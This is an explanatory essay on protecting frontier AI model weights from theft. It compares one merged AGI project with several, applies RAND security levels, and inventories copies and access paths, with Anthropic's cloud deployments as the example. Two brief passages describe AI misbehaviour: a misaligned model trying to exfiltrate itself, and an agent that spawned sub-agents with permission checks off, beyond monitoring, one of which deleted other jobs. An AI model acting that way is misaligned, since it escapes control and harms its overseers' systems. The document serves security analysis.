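# Securing frontier AI model weights: a few concentrated holders or many dispersed ones

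## What weight theft is, and what "few" and "many" can mean

The weights of an AI model are the numbers set during its training. A developer sets up a structure of layers and connections, called the architecture, and passes enormous amounts of data through it while a program gradually adjusts the numbers. The resulting file or files hold what the model has learned, and anyone who loads them onto enough suitable chips can run the model. A frontier model is at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. Most companies that train frontier models keep the files to themselves and sell access over the internet.

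Anyone who copies a model's weight files has the model. Policymakers therefore have to ask whether frontier weights are safer with one or a few well-funded holders or with many. A holder is any organisation that has the weights on machines it owns or rents. The question is hard to settle, partly because "theft" and "few" each have several meanings, and an argument that works for one meaning often fails for another.

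### What a thief gets

A frontier model costs far more to train than to run, and a thief who steals its weights avoids the training cost. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, puts that cost at hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, data and engineering. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, named only two things that someone with the weights still needs. One is computing power, which at the time cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The other is the architecture, which the thief might infer from the weights.

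Weights are also easier to guard than most of what a developer knows. An engineer can memorize an architecture and leave with it. Algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how behind a model, are even harder to guard. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes them as scattered over code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Weights are files in definite places, so it makes sense to count the copies, which nobody could do for know-how.

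Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) refers to "multi-terabyte model weights" and lists, among the company's defences, limits on how fast data can leave sensitive systems. These limits make a theft slower and easier to notice. Sending two terabytes takes about 44 hours at 100 megabits per second, and about six months at one megabit per second. The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly over whether a holder can impose such limits without crippling legitimate work. Two terabytes also fit on a pocket-sized drive, so limiting network speed helps only if someone also guards against a drive being carried out.

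A thief who steals weights copies them and leaves the original in place, so the holder may not notice. According to RAND, most campaigns by advanced, persistent attackers run for years before anyone discovers them. The holder also cannot recall the stolen copy, whereas the provider of a hosted model can cut off access to it. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when a US export order shut down versions of Anthropic's Mythos model in June 2026, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA lost its access while some early testers kept theirs. Such an order cannot disable a copy on a thief's own machines. The same is true of copies of an open-weight model, whose weights the developer publishes for anyone to download. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) starts from the fact that developers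 lose control at publication.

RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports on models from Meta and Mistral. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports no confirmed and publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. The two may be using different definitions, since a leak can begin with someone who had the file legitimately and passed it on. Exfiltration, meaning any movement of the weights out of the holder's systems without permission, covers both. The lack of publicly confirmed thefts is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because many of the national security experts RAND spoke to said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

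The thief also escapes the developer's safeguards. Some of these run beside the model on the developer's servers, so they aren't stolen with the weights. Anthropic lists classifiers that screen conversations as they happen, later monitoring, and checks on who may have an exemption. Other safeguards, such as a trained tendency to refuse certain requests, are in or close to the weights, as *AI Security Priorities* points out, and so are copied with them. But the thief can train the model further, which can weaken or remove those refusals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likens stolen weights to open ones, potentially with none of the mitigations, in the hands of people with no reputation or licence to lose.

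### Theft, unauthorised use and sabotage

Security engineers distinguish the confidentiality of an asset from its integrity and its availability. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the strongest level of protection, calls for all three for frontier models. Weight theft is a loss of confidentiality. Sabotage is an attack on integrity or availability, as when an intruder poisons the training data, plants a hidden behaviour in the model, or destroys the files or the data centre.

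Unauthorised use is also different from weight theft. Someone with a stolen password, or a cleverly worded request that gets past the filters, can make a model do forbidden work, but the model still runs on the developer's machines and the developer can close the account. Anthropic treats resistance to misuse and resistance to weight theft as separate aims of its protections. RAND excluded misuse of legitimate access from its study, along with integrity and availability.

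Some cases of weight theft are borderline. Distillation, training one model on another's outputs, copies some of a model's ability without access to its weights, but RAND lists it among the ways to steal a model. Thiergart and colleagues also include a misaligned AI model that tries to exfiltrate itself. They class this as an insider threat and expect defences against states to cover much of it.

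Having more holders of model weights helps protect against sabotage but increases exposure to theft. A second copy at a second site protects against fire, failure and attack, but it also gives a thief another place to look. Thiergart and colleagues observe that a state may want a rival's capabilities for itself or may want to deny them to the rival, so states have reason to try both theft and sabotage. An industry of many developers may well be harder to cripple, but that is no reason to think its weights are harder to steal.

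### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

Discussions of weight security mostly use the vocabulary of a 2024 RAND study. RAND interviewed 32 experts from national security, the security industry and frontier AI companies, and compiled 38 attack vectors, or techniques that bring an attacker closer to the weights. These fall into nine categories, including malicious code, stolen credentials, break-ins, compromised suppliers and the recruitment of staff. The experts then judged how feasible each vector was for five classes of attacker, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"). RAND used these judgements to define five benchmark security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level is a list of measures that includes everything in the levels below it. RAND generally placed a measure at the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use the technique it counters.

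| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One person with limited skill, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals after easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less skill but real access |
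| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state infrastructure behind them |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted these definitions unchanged in 2026, and journalists use them too. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that places OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3.

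The security levels are less exact than they look because they rest on expert opinion rather than observed rates of break-in, and the experts agreed only about the lowest levels. On the top two levels, some experts RAND met thought the SL3 measures would hold off everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND also defines the levels cautiously. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart its attackers (most of them, at SL2 and SL4), while at SL5 someone could plausibly make that claim.

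Still, the definitions bear on the question of few or many holders. The feasibility scores refer to a single operation, and RAND warns that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. That number depends heavily on the class of attacker. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations. If there were ten developers, a state would not have to choose which ones to target with OC4 operations, but it probably would with OC5 operations.

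RAND also stresses that the categories of attack are separate ways to steal the same weights, so strength against one does not make up for weakness against another. Because one breach is enough, security is only as good as the weakest link. This applies within a company and, if several companies hold models of similar capability, across them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework, which recommends security level 4 for models that can automate AI research and adds that the frontier field as a whole must adopt it. That condition is sensible, because if one developer pays for level 4 while an equal competitor stays at level 2, the main effect is to shift theft attempts to the competitor.

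### Developers, copies and access paths

When people talk about concentration, they usually mean the number of developers. But a thief needs one copy of the weights and one way to reach it, and the number of developers doesn't determine how many copies there are or how many ways there are to reach them.

A copy is one stored or running instance of the weights at one site. RAND distinguished five environments in which weights need protection: training, research, the developer's internal use, the public service over the internet, and installations where a separate organisation runs the model. A developer may have copies in all five, and several in some. For example, Anthropic serves one model directly and through three outside cloud platforms. In the fifth environment, the customer becomes a holder without having developed the model. A forgotten duplicate can undo otherwise comprehensive security,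 and RAND lists less secure duplicates as a separate attack vector.

An access path is any person, account, machine, supplier or network link through which someone could reach a copy of the weights. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or infeasible. RAND suggests letting staff work with the model through narrow interfaces that do not allow them to read out the file. This would partly resolve the dispute, because the number of paths can shrink faster than the number of staff.

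Suppliers are harder to remove. The forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a company's weights are at most as secure as the firms whose computers it uses. This is slightly too strong as a general rule, because chips that decrypt the weights only internally could in principle prevent the data center's owner from reading them. Thiergart and colleagues specify such chips for SL5, but they also find gaps in current commercial hardware, whose makers do not claim that it resists physical attack. For now, a cloud provider's staff and systems therefore belong on the list of paths. If several developers rent from the same provider, one flaw there may expose all of them at once (a common-mode failure), so adding up their risks as if they were independent gives the wrong total.

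An invented example shows how far the three counts can part:

- One developer holds the only frontier model, runs it at 20 sites and lets 1,000 people reach the files.
- Five developers hold equally capable models, each at two isolated sites, with 30 people apiece.

The first line has one developer, 20 copies and 1,000 people with access, while the second has five developers, 10 copies and 150 people. The first arrangement is therefore more concentrated by number of companies but offers more ways in. Having fewer ways in does not by itself make the second arrangement safer, because all five security teams have to be good and a thief can target the weakest. Two copies behind the same strong controls may also add less risk than one copy behind poor controls, so the counts cannot replace an estimate of how good the controls are.

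The example depends on the five models being equally capable. If one were a year ahead, the other four would be no substitute for a thief who wanted the best, and for that thief the arrangement would be concentrated however many companies there were. If one of the five companies published its weights, there would be little left to steal at that level of capability. RAND likewise says that once a model is public, securing particular copies of it has no value.

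A comparison that evidence can settle therefore needs to specify the copies and access paths in a concentrated arrangement, where one or a few organisations hold frontier weights, and in a dispersed one, where many hold weights of similar capability. For each class of attacker *k*, from OC1 to OC5, it also needs the probability *P*ₖ that such an attacker obtains at least one set of frontier weights within a fixed period, and the harm *H*ₖ that would follow. Concentration helps security if it lowers the sum of *P*ₖ × *H*ₖ over the five classes. It could lower some terms while raising others. A sole developer might shut out criminals almost completely and still leave the world worse off if it attracted more of the top-priority state operations, or if losing the only frontier model did far more damage than losing one of ten.

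## The arguments for one guarded project and for several

Much of the published argument over concentration and theft concerns a single Western project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the useful work people do. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, written by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson for the research organisation Forethought, compares such a project with several competing ones. They published it as a rough note in December 2024 and revised it in March 2025. Its short section on theft contains most of the considerations that other writers have raised, and readers on the forum LessWrong criticised it in detail.

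In the forum version, *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, Hadshar and Davidson use "centralising" to mean merging the existing projects or shutting down all but the leading one. Only one organisation would then do pre-training, the long first phase in which a model acquires most of its abilities. Putting five companies under one strict regulator would not count as centralising, because there would still be five projects.

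A single project in this sense could still leave many holders of model weights. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that, to limit its power, the project might only pre-train and test models, and share access to nearly the best ones with private companies that adapt and sell them. If those companies received the weight files, merging developers into one project would still leave many places to steal weights from. There would be fewer such places if the companies could only use the models over the internet.

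### How a merger changes the defence

Hadshar and Davidson argue that a single project would have a smaller attack surface, meaning fewer points where an attacker could try to get in, because it would have fewer security systems that could fail and perhaps fewer models to protect. It would also have more to spend on security than any of the separate projects, and its close ties to the US government would give it access to the strongest protection the government has. They conclude that, all else being equal, the weights would be harder to steal.

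They then give reasons why all else might not be equal. Some of the attack surface grows with the total number of people and buildings, however many organisations these belong to. In the forum discussion, one of the two gave the example of a government that merges three labs of 100 employees each, then expands the merged project to 1,000 employees to beat China. Suppose that each separate project, with its own security system, adds a fixed exposure *a*, and each employee adds *b*. The three labs then have an exposure of 3*a* + 300*b*, and the merged project has *a* + 1,000*b*. The merged project is more exposed if *a* is less than 350*b*, that is, if one more project adds less exposure than 350 more employees.

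Nobody has measured *a* or *b*, and the formula crudely treats all employees alike. An employee with no access to the weights adds much less exposure than an engineer who can copy them. A large project that kept most of its staff away from the weights could therefore have a smaller attack surface than three small labs that did not.

One commenter objected to the comparison, arguing that if total resources stay the same, a merger should reduce the attack surface because defenders would have one set of software libraries to check instead of three. This is correct for a merger without expansion, but Hadshar and Davidson expect expansion because they think the most likely reason for a merger is a national push to outdo China. A government could in principle merge projects without enlarging them.

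The advantage in resources is also less certain than it looks. Hadshar and Davidson point out that the government could provide strong security to several projects or require it of them, and that companies would have good reason to comply with enormous revenues at stake. Research might also make strong security cheaper. They concede in a footnote that high standards may be hard to audit, which is a serious problem for their argument because without audits nobody can tell which companies fall short.

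### Whether one project would provoke heavier attacks

Hadshar and Davidson's main worry about a single project is that it might provoke more serious attacks, and provoke them earlier, before its defences were ready. *Should there be just one western AGI project?* preserves their original wording, in which they wrote that one project's weights would be harder to steal but that the "incentive" to steal them would be stronger.

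A commenter replied that this compares the two arrangements at the same date, when a merged project with pooled chips might well have a better model, which would be more worth stealing. The commenter preferred to compare them at the same level of capability. The incentive to steal the model is then the same under either arrangement, but the merged project guards it better, so theft is less likely. The merged project might reach that capability sooner, but the commenter wanted to treat this as a separate effect.

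Davidson replied in the discussion that he expected China to try much harder to steal the weights if the US government pooled the country's resources to build AGI as fast as possible than if private companies reached the same capability. The commenter found this plausible but said that it describes a government following another's example or competing for competition's sake. The commenter thought "motivation" would be a better word for this than "incentive", and the revised note uses "motivation".

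In the same exchange, Hadshar also gave a more ordinary reason why China might react, which is that a merger would signal that its main rival thinks AGI is worth an all-out effort. If the Chinese government had doubted this, it might sensibly raise its own estimate of what the weights are worth. Its incentive to steal them really would then change even if the model's capability stayed the same, because its beliefs about the model would have changed.

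But the signal from a merger matters only to a government that is still undecided about AGI. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, that China's leaders were probably not fully convinced about AGI and so were not yet making their most extreme efforts. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) is more pessimistic about the same period, claiming that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab. If China already spies on the labs as hard as it can, a merger can hardly provoke it to do more. But penetration alone doesn't prove that China is trying its hardest, since even a modest effort might get into a poorly defended company.

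Another commenter questioned the emphasis on early attacks and argued that it would be more natural to ask how much an attack costs and how much harm a successful one would do. A model stolen early is weaker, and if it is not dangerous in itself and cannot automate AI research, the theft may not matter much. One of the note's two authors agreed that early theft might do less harm, but doubted that strong security would be in place by the time models became dangerous, with or without a merger.

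Estimating cost and harm separately is better, but it does not remove the concern about early attacks. RAND found that advanced attackers often go unnoticed for years, so intruders who break in early and find only a weak model may keep their access and steal a stronger one later.

A merger's effect on timing is also uncertain. Pooled chips might speed up development and leave less time for security work, while bureaucracy might slow development down. One participant added that a single project could more easily stop to investigate a warning sign.

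### Weaker thieves and China

Hadshar and Davidson say it is unclear whether centralising lowers the overall chance of theft, but they think it is more likely to keep the weights from spreading to weaker actors than to stop China from getting them. They reason that fewer attackers can steal weights that are harder to steal, but that China is among the most capable attackers and would be even more motivated than others because it is in a race with the US.

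Suppose, using invented numbers, that a serious Chinese operation has a 30% chance of success against several projects and a 15% chance against a single one. If merging the projects leads China to mount two independent operations instead of one, its chance of at least one success is about 28%, slightly lower than before. With three operations it is about 39%. So the merger backfires only if China more than doubles its effort. A criminal gang that is already spending all it has cannot do this, so the merger makes the weights harder for it to steal.

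One reader objected that greater difficulty should discourage China too. The reply was that China is more competent than other attackers, so the same increase in difficulty discourages it less, that it already had stronger reasons to steal, and that a merger might add to those reasons by intensifying the race and reducing China's chance of building AGI without theft. China's competence and existing reasons explain why a merger would reduce the chance of theft by China less than the chance of theft by a gang. Only the added reasons could cancel or reverse that reduction. The pessimistic half of the conclusion therefore depends on a merger provoking China, and neither Hadshar nor Davidson offers a precedent for that.

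A merger can protect the weights from weaker thieves only if those thieves had a real chance of stealing them from the separate projects. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that private companies were far from resisting ordinary economic espionage but probably could learn to, and that they would need the government's help against an all-out effort by China. If he was right, a government project would help mostly against the strongest attackers, roughly the reverse of what Hadshar and Davidson expect. Their view is more plausible if some of the separate projects are badly run and likely to stay so, because a gang can then target the easiest one.

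Weaker actors might also obtain the weights second-hand. A state that steals a model could sell it or share it with an ally, and another thief could take it from wherever the state stores or runs it. If a merger does not change China's chance of stealing the weights, weaker actors could still get them this way. The split conclusion is a reasonable guess about the direction of the effect, but it does not show how large the benefit would be.

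### The weakest of several projects

One commenter on LessWrong did not believe that several projects could come close to the security of one, because together they are only as secure as the weakest. The commenter added that more projects mean more people who can leak information or spy.

The longer copy of the discussion has a fuller version of the argument. The commenter who makes it expects a government project to care about security at least as much as the average company does. But companies differ, and a thief will find the careless ones. The commenter uses admittedly made-up numbers: if a single project has a 50% chance of theft and each of three projects has a 33% chance, the chance of at least one theft from the three is 70%. The argument assumes that the projects have models of similar capability. The commenter calls this a bad assumption, but says supporters of several projects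 have to make it, because they want to spread power and very unequal projects would not spread it much.

One of the note's authors agreed that a single project would probably be more secure, but not that this was obvious. The author thought the important question was whether several projects could be secure enough, given the risk and how much of it people will tolerate, and estimated that the US government could bring two to five projects to SL4, and maybe to SL5. The author also disputed the point about spies, because a merged project that was part of a national push might employ more people than the separate ones.

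Setting a threshold is a sensible way to frame the question, but several projects meet it only if the least secure one does, and someone has to be able to check. Defending against top-priority state operations, which everyone in this discussion fears most, also requires SL5. The estimate for SL5 is a "maybe" from people who say in the note that they are not security experts. The commenter gave no reason why a government that can secure one project could not secure two.

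In a later exchange, the Forethought side judged that two projects are probably better overall than one, and probably better than six. That judgement covers many considerations besides theft, but it shows how narrow the disagreement is. The defenders of several projects have in mind a handful under government protection, and nobody in the discussion argues that the weights would be safer with dozens of holders.

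### Government help and merger in the strategy papers

Other writers have taken positions on a national or international project as part of a larger strategy, and most of them discuss theft. Aschenbrenner argued most forcefully for a government project. *Lock Down the Labs* reports an unnamed security expert's estimate that even after a complete private crash programme, China could probably still steal the weights if that were its first priority. The expert thought only something like a government project could reduce the probability to single digits. Aschenbrenner himself argued that only a government can vet staff intensively, threaten them with prison for leaks, guard data centres like military bases and draw on what intelligence agencies know about state attacks.

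He also described a failure of competition in which a company that accepts a 10% slowdown for security may lose ground to its rivals, even though the country would be better off if every company accepted it. This is a good reason to expect too little security from competing developers. A merger would solve the problem, and so would an enforceable rule that bound all of them equally.

In *IV. The Project*, a later part of the series, Aschenbrenner predicted that by some point between late 2026 and 2028 the leading labs would merge, more or less voluntarily, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location. He considered security alone, in some sense, enough to make a government project necessary. But his security argument supports only government involvement, and he needs other arguments for the merger, such as pooling chips and talent. He compares the government's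 relationship with the labs to the US defence department's relationship with Boeing and Lockheed Martin, which are separate companies. The project would also not be small outside its core research team, since he wanted the machines that serve the model to users to be protected as intensely as those that train it, and expected the serving machines to be much more numerous.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites RAND's finding that it may be impossible to stop well-resourced states from stealing weights without government assistance. That finding does not by itself justify a merger, because a government can assist more than one company. Centralising also would not remove the companies' existing weaknesses. *America's Superintelligence Project* includes a warning that a national project built on existing supply chains could inherit their flaws. *Can the US Prevent AGI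 from Being Stolen?*, an April 2025 commentary by Tschirhart and Stockton in AI Frontiers, opens with the secret wartime town of Los Alamos but concludes that protecting weights from foreign adversaries would take unprecedented security.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue against a single national project that aims at a monopoly. They say that rivals would see it, feel threatened and be able to attack it, and that putting the site underground would not keep out hackers or stop insiders from betraying it. They include the theft of weights among the escalating hostile moves that rival states might make. Much of their argument is about sabotage, however, and a project that is easy to disable may still be hard to steal from. The points about hackers and insiders do apply to theft, but also to private companies, so by themselves they give no reason to prefer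 several projects. The argument that a single project would provoke rivals does give a reason, and here Hendrycks and colleagues agree with Hadshar and Davidson. On information security, Hendrycks and colleagues mainly want to keep weights away from rogue actors such as terrorists.

Forethought's later note, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), tentatively favours a US-led coalition of democracies. It claims that a temporary monopoly would make the weights easier to secure against theft, that more government involvement could give better security than regulated private enterprise, and that more participating countries could make security harder than in a project run by the US alone. A single project shared by nine governments involves nine sets of officials, laws and intelligence services, so counting organisations would miss this last effect.

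The proposal names nine founding countries. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt the weights and distribute parts of them so that decrypting them would require the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). This is meant to stop the US from seizing the model for itself, and it should also hinder theft of stored copies. It would do less to protect copies in use, since data centres have to decrypt the weights to run the model unless special chips keep them hidden, and half of the project's data centres would be outside the US.

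The 2026 note also includes a way to make theft less attractive, which the earlier debate lacked. Countries that refrain from training frontier models and from cyberattacks on members would receive cheap access to the project's models, a share of the profits and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Those that refused would lose all AI-related trade. A government that trusted the promise would have less reason to steal, but one that was shut out would have more reason, and it might also be the most capable thief.

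### The facts in dispute

The writers agree that weights are worth protecting and that government help would improve the protection. Their disagreements about theft come down to matters of fact:

- How much security a well-funded company can achieve alone. Aschenbrenner thought it could withstand ordinary espionage but not an all-out Chinese effort.
- Whether a government can protect two to five projects as well as one, and can find out which of them is falling behind.
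- How much the separate projects differ in security, and whether the worst protected has a model good enough to be worth stealing.
- Whether a merged project would have more people, sites and copies than the separate projects together, and how many of those people could reach the weights.
- Whether China would try harder to steal a model of given capability because a national project had built it, or is already trying as hard as it can.
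- Whether criminals and weaker states have a real chance of stealing weights from separate companies, and how likely they are to get them from a state that has already done so.
- Whether a merger would bring dangerous models closer faster than it brought the security to protect them.

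## Counting the copies of a model and the ways to reach them

Whether one merged project would have more people, sites and copies than several separate ones is a matter of counting, and a developer can already do the counting for the models it has. The result is an inventory of every place that holds the weights and of everyone and everything that can reach them there. A developer could draw one up like this:

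1. Decide which weight files are worth stealing. Product names are a poor guide, because one file may serve several products.
2. Find every place that stores or runs each file: training clusters, research machines, the data centres that answer customers, backups, government networks and customers' own premises.
3. For each place, write down which company owns the building, which one administers the machines and who holds the keys that decrypt the file.
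4. List the people, accounts, programs and suppliers that could read the file there. Keep a separate list of those that could only send the model requests.
5. Mark the paths that lead to more than one place, such as an administrator's account that works at twenty sites.
6. Search the storage systems for copies that nobody listed, and repeat the whole exercise whenever a new model or data centre comes into service.

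Product names can mislead about how many sets of weights a developer has. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic sells Fable to everyone and offers Mythos to vetted customers, but anyone who steals the weights of one has the other as well. The same training run also produces files that never become products. Anthropic takes snapshots of a model during training, and one version, called "helpful-only", has no safeguards. A thief might prefer that version because it needs no further training to remove its refusals.

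A busy data centre may run hundreds of instances of one model. It makes sense to count these as a single copy if the same controls protect them all, because a thief who has taken one gains nothing by taking another. Conversely, a model of several terabytes does not fit in one chip's memory, so operators spread it over many chips, and a thief who reads out one chip gets only a fragment.

Paths are harder to count than copies because they overlap. If three administrators can each log in to the same twenty sites, there are sixty combinations of person and site, but a spy who wants to bribe someone has three people to choose from, and a burglar has twenty buildings. The inventory should record both the number of people and the number of sites, because neither can replace the other.

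Software belongs on the list too. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes how an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents with their permission checks switched off, and Anthropic's monitoring covered none of them. The company noticed only because one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Nothing suggests that these agents reached any weights. But an inventory that listed only people would have missed them, because they acted under the employee's account.

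### Anthropic's published inventory

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report ends with a table that sorts the company's models into categories and lists the "surfaces" on which each runs. The version below is arranged by surface and also lists who operates the machines.

| Surface | Models there in February 2026 | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5, older models, some fine-tuned versions | Amazon |
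| Google Vertex | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5, older models | Google |
| Microsoft Azure | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5, older models | Microsoft |
| Anthropic's own service | The same, and some fine-tuned versions | Anthropic, on rented capacity |
| AWS Secret Cloud and AWS Top Secret Cloud | Claude Gov, a version for national security work | Amazon |
| Internal only | Research models and models that help to train others | Anthropic |

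Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model at the time, ran on four surfaces. The table implies at least three sites, one for each cloud company, since Anthropic's own service might share a building with one of them. The real number is almost certainly much larger. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* notes that many Amazon and Google regions (groups of data centres in one area) offer Claude, and infers that the weights sit in a large number of ordinary data centres.

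Anthropic made the table mainly to judge how its models behave and who uses them, so it has columns for usage, capability and alignment but none for buildings, backups, training clusters or staff. Anyone estimating the risk of theft would have to add all four.

Some of what it contains is reassuring. It has no category for models on customers' own premises. The versions that customers fine-tune also run on Anthropic's service or on Bedrock, so a customer can adapt a model without holding its weights. The government copies are probably hard for a criminal to reach, because every user has at least a Secret clearance and works inside an accredited network. They were also not the most valuable copies to steal, since the most capable of them derived from Sonnet 4.5. But Anthropic does not monitor how those users work with the model, so it would have to rely on the government and Amazon to notice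 anything unusual.

The internal models matter more than their place at the bottom of the table suggests. In February none of them was more capable than Opus 4.6, but by August Anthropic had one, "Model 2", that was somewhat more capable than anything it sold. The company told Axios that Model 2 is one of many exploratory versions it routinely trains and doesn't intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the theft of Model 2 would be extremely bad, and complained that Anthropic still does not aim to stop state attackers. A count of copies based on the public price list would have missed Model 2, the most valuable file. There are probably few copies of it, though, because no customer needs to reach it.

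### More providers, at home and abroad

An inventory like this goes out of date within months. The February table omits SpaceX, but Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* lists it among Anthropic's computing providers, along with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites SpaceX's prospectus, which shows Anthropic paying $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity in two clusters of data centres. These clusters will probably hold weights whether they are used to train models or to serve them.

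Anthropic's August 2026 risk report named this growth as a reason theft will become harder to prevent. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* summarises the passage as saying that the attack surface grows as new computing capacity comes online at providers whose security varies in maturity. The weakest-link problem therefore exists even within a single company.

One provider can also appear in the inventory twice. AI Radar's *AWS announces Claude Fable 5, the first generally available Mythos-class model* (2026) describes two ways to use that model on Amazon's cloud, one operated by Amazon and the other by Anthropic. Different people administer the model in each case, even if the machines are in the same building. On the route that Amazon operates, Amazon keeps a separate account for each developer's models, which the developer cannot access, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input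 and output data with model providers*. Amazon presents this to customers as a way to keep their data private from Anthropic, but it also improves security because Anthropic's own staff can't reach that copy of the model. However, Anthropic has to trust what Amazon tells it about who else can.

The same business also puts copies abroad, because some customers must by law keep their data in a particular part of the world, and a cloud company can serve them only if it runs the model there. Each copy brings in local technicians and suppliers, and a government that can give them orders. Outsiders can learn from region lists roughly where these copies are, but not how many buildings each region has or who works in them.

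The same count for OpenAI or Google would have to start from cloud contracts and region lists. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported in August that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Google owns many of the data centres that run its models, so it should have fewer outside operators than OpenAI, which rents much of its capacity. Google could still have many sites and technicians.

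### Whether cloud staff count as insiders

People who work for cloud companies are probably the largest group with some way to reach the weights. Anthropic and one of its critics have disagreed publicly about whether the company promises to protect the weights against them. Anthropic's stronger set of safeguards, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), is meant to protect weights against most attackers, including corporate espionage teams, but not against "sophisticated insiders" or states that specifically target the company.

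Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, published *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* on the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host Claude. The RSP, or Responsible Scaling Policy, is Anthropic's framework for catastrophic risks. Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with Anthropic in AI. Habryka argued that if a senior executive at one of them ordered a theft, the company's espionage team would have almost unlimited physical access to machines that run Claude. The team could alter the access logs or redirect the traffic that sets up a new machine. He concluded that a competent team could then extract the weights without much difficulty, so Anthropic was not protected against an attacker that its policy had promised to stop.

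Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applies its ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deploys models, with no exception for clouds. He would not discuss particular partners. In a short follow-up email, he pointed to a May 2025 change that excluded sophisticated insiders from the policy. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, likewise said that Habryka's scenario was out of scope. He doubted that these companies have teams for stealing from partners, or that executives would approve such a theft, at least until AI is far more capable.

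Habryka objected that hardly anyone would take "insiders" to include another company's employees. The policy defined sophisticated insiders as those with access to "systems that process model weights". He estimated that, if this covers cloud companies, it excludes 2,000 to 3,000 people from Anthropic's promise. He and the people he had asked would have expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky answered that he had meant only people with authorised access to the weights themselves. He thought fewer of these worked at partners than at Anthropic, and he could not explain why the policy referred to systems. He later added that the promise covers partner employees who can touch the machines but lack this authorisation. His impression was that Anthropic is highly protected against them, though he did not know every detail of how it vets its partners.

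This makes the policy more sensible but the factual claim more demanding. If technicians and most executives at the cloud companies are in scope, Anthropic has to be able to stop people who can physically reach its machines, and neither Clinton nor Karnofsky publicly explained how it does so. Habryka did not believe it can, though he also thought an attempt unlikely. He put the chance that at least one of the three companies has a team capable of it at about 50%, and the chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6%. These are one outsider's guesses, and the 6% covers any attempt, whether or not it succeeds.

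Anthropic has since replaced the policy with a version that Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call its most significant update yet. But Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which belongs to the new version, still defines sophisticated insiders by their access to systems that process weights and still lists corporate espionage among the threats it covers. It does not place cloud companies' employees in either category, so both readings remain possible.

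The definition matters less for an inventory than it did in the argument. In a threat model, a company sets out whom it commits to stopping. Others can steal weights too, so the inventory has to include them whichever reading is right.

### The contractors who reached Mythos Preview

In April 2026, someone outside Anthropic told the company that a few contractors were using its models without authorization. The contractors worked for data-labelling vendors, firms that supply people to rate and write training examples. They had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key, a string of characters that a program sends with each request to show that it may use a model. According to The Next Web, this access was available for several weeks. For about two of those weeks it included Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, with no filter to block dangerous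 biology. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning of it and fixed the flaw the same day.

The contractors got no weights or customer data and did not get into the company's core networks. They used a model without authorisation rather than stealing it, so the episode is poor evidence that the weights were in danger. Mowshowitz's main worry about it was distillation.

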